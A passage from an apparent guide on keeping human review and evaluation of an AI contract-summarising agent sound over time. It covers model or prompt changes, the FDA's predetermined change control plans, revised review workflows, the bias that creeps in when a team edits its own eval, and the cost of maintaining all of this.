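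An alarm could mean that the agent has become worse, the contracts harder, or the lawyers stricter. To find out which, the company can run the current agent on last quarter's contracts and have lawyers regrade stored summaries without knowing their age. If the agent does as well as before on the old contracts and the lawyers grade the old summaries as before, the new contracts are probably harder.

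### Changes that should bring back fuller review

Some changes make past results less relevant before any audit could detect a problem. The company should decide in advance how to respond to each:

| Change | Why past results may not apply | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent may make different errors | Check every summary until the new agent has its own record |
| New prompt | A fix for one clause may affect another | Rerun the eval, then check every summary for a trial period |
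| New tool or data source | The agent may miss files that it used to find | Check which files it opens, as well as the summaries |
| New type of task | Lawyers have never checked this work | Check every case of that type |
| New policy | The old criteria and labels are out of date | Update them, and check the affected part of every summary |
| Serious incident | Similar errors may have gone unnoticed | Check every similar case and search past summaries |

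A new version can also go to the most careful reviewers first. Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, describes doing this in *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*. The company gives a new model to a few clinicians it has trained to edit especially carefully, and releases the model more widely only if it serves them better. Their edits are better evidence than an average user's, but these clinicians may catch errors that an average user would let through.

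The company also has to be able to return to full review. If it has kept only two lawyers, they can check about 320 of the week's 1,000 summaries, and the rest have to wait or go out unreviewed. So a realistic plan includes a way to slow the agent down or go back to its previous version.

### Deciding the tests before the change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this idea for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer that significantly changes such a device normally has to apply to the FDA again. But if its original application includes a predetermined change control plan and the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

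The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, including the results they must achieve and how test data will be kept separate from training data. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In a webinar, the FDA gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The system's plan lets the manufacturer make it faster, provided its accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application. But a version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs one, because the plan doesn't cover that change.

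The contract company could write a similar plan for moving to a newer version of its supplier's model. It might require that the new agent lose no more than two tasks on the frozen core, and that lawyers find at most nine serious errors in its first 500 live summaries. If lawyers catch 60% of serious errors, an agent that makes them in 2% of summaries would pass the second test about 92% of the time, and one that makes them in 5% would pass about 7% of the time. If the new agent failed either test, the company would go back to the old one.

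The FDA's plans cover changes to the device, not reductions in the number of people who check its work. The plans have an outside reviewer, which a company's own plan lacks. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that the FDA's guidance doesn't yet set accuracy thresholds for AI judges. They want manufacturers to use clinical evidence that doesn't depend on the judge to test any change the judge selected.

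### Revising the workflow

Sometimes the best response to a failure is to check the work at an earlier stage. Suppose audits trace 10 of the week's 20 errors to missing documents, such as side letters that the database doesn't link to the contract. The agent could list the documents it plans to use, and a lawyer could check the list in two minutes. Checking the lists for 1,000 contracts a week would cost about $6,700. If the lawyers caught 8 of the 10 errors this way, each would cost about $830 to catch, compared with $4,170 when they check every finished summary.

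The 8 in 10 figure is an assumption, and checking the plan can't prevent the agent from misreading the right document. So the lawyers would still need to check finished summaries of high-risk contracts, but they could stop looking for missing documents at that stage if audits confirmed that the plan check was working.

The company can also change how work passes between the agent, the judge and the lawyers. At Meta, the judge and a first reviewer assess each sampled conversation independently, so the judge's assessment can't influence the reviewer. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both assessments and decides. For one agent, this process was 82% accurate in determining whether the customer's task had been completed, compared with 76% for the judge alone and 68% for people alone. For another agent, it was 82% accurate, compared with 75% for either alone. Luo and Gao report no confidence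 intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

A process that escalates only disagreements between the judge and the first reviewer never escalates an error that both miss. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend also auditing a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

If a workflow leaves experts with less to do, it also has to keep them in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) addresses a similar risk, that people gradually stop understanding the research AI systems produce. It proposes regular audits of their understanding. If people didn't understand 5% of the work, auditors would need to check 45 random items to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that people didn't understand.

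Lawyers at the contract company would also get practice from the 20 contracts a month they summarise unaided for comparison with the agent. Once checked, their summaries can serve as reference answers for new eval tasks.

### Does constant revision move the goalposts?

A team that controls both the agent and the eval can raise the agent's score by changing the eval, even when acting in good faith. Suppose an agent passes 95 of 100 tasks, and the team examines the five failures and removes three as unfair. The score rises to 95 out of 97, or 98%. If the team had examined the passes as closely, it might have found three that the grader should have failed.

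The company can reduce this bias by examining as many passes as failures, and by having someone decide whether a task is faulty without knowing which agents passed it. It should also record the reason for every change and report scores on both the old and new versions. Anthropic found that eval maintenance worked best when a dedicated team owned the infrastructure and subject-matter experts and product teams contributed most of the tasks. When deciding whether to cut review, the contract company could also give the hidden reserve to a lawyer whose budget doesn't benefit from the cut.

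Leaving the eval unchanged doesn't solve the problem either, because engineers can keep adjusting the agent to fit it. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of a prompt meant to make medical AI systems less overconfident. According to the study's AI judge, the prompt cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but it also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A team that looked only at overconfidence would have adopted a harmful change.

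These precautions make it harder to change the standard by accident, but a manager determined to cut review can still lower the required score. The FDA's rules are stricter because changing an approved plan generally requires a new application. Within a company, the closest equivalent is a rule that nobody can lower the required score after seeing the results.

### Does it use up the time it saves?

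All this work takes experts' time. For the contract company, four weeks of it might look like this:

| Work | Lawyers' hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing 400 random summaries | 100 | $20,000 |
| Reading the trajectories of 100 of them | 25 | $5,000 |
| Writing or repairing 10 eval tasks | 20 | $4,000 |
| Relabelling 50 gold-set summaries, with two lawyers on each | 25 | $5,000 |
| Summarising 20 contracts without the agent | 20 | $4,000 |
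| **Total** | **190** | **$38,000** |

Maintenance therefore costs $9,500 a week. In the earlier example, having lawyers check only the riskiest 20% of summaries saved $22,000 a week compared with full review, after counting the cost of escaped errors. Maintenance reduces that saving to $12,500. The true saving would be somewhat higher, because the lawyers would have read about a fifth of the audited summaries anyway.

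The objection is therefore right for small workloads. Most of these costs stay the same when there are fewer contracts, but the saving shrinks. On these figures, a company with fewer than about 430 summaries a week would spend more on maintenance than it saved. With 100 a week, the audit alone would amount to full review.

Suppliers can spread the cost of an eval over many customers. Alexander reports that more than 100 legal experts contributed to Thomson Reuters' eval, which took over 15,000 hours of legal and engineering work. At the contract company's rate of $200 an hour, that time would cost $3 million, far too much for one workflow. But according to *From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025), CoCounsel has more than 20,000 customer organisations, so the cost comes to about $150 each.

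According to Alexander and Nodler, when CoCounsel's document-review feature moves to a new model, a lawyer compares its answers with ideal responses, a program scores several hundred test cases, and engineers revise the prompts until the problems are gone. The tests continue several times a day after the release. A customer benefits from this work but still has to audit its own contracts, because the supplier's test cases may not include the kinds of documents on which the agent fails.
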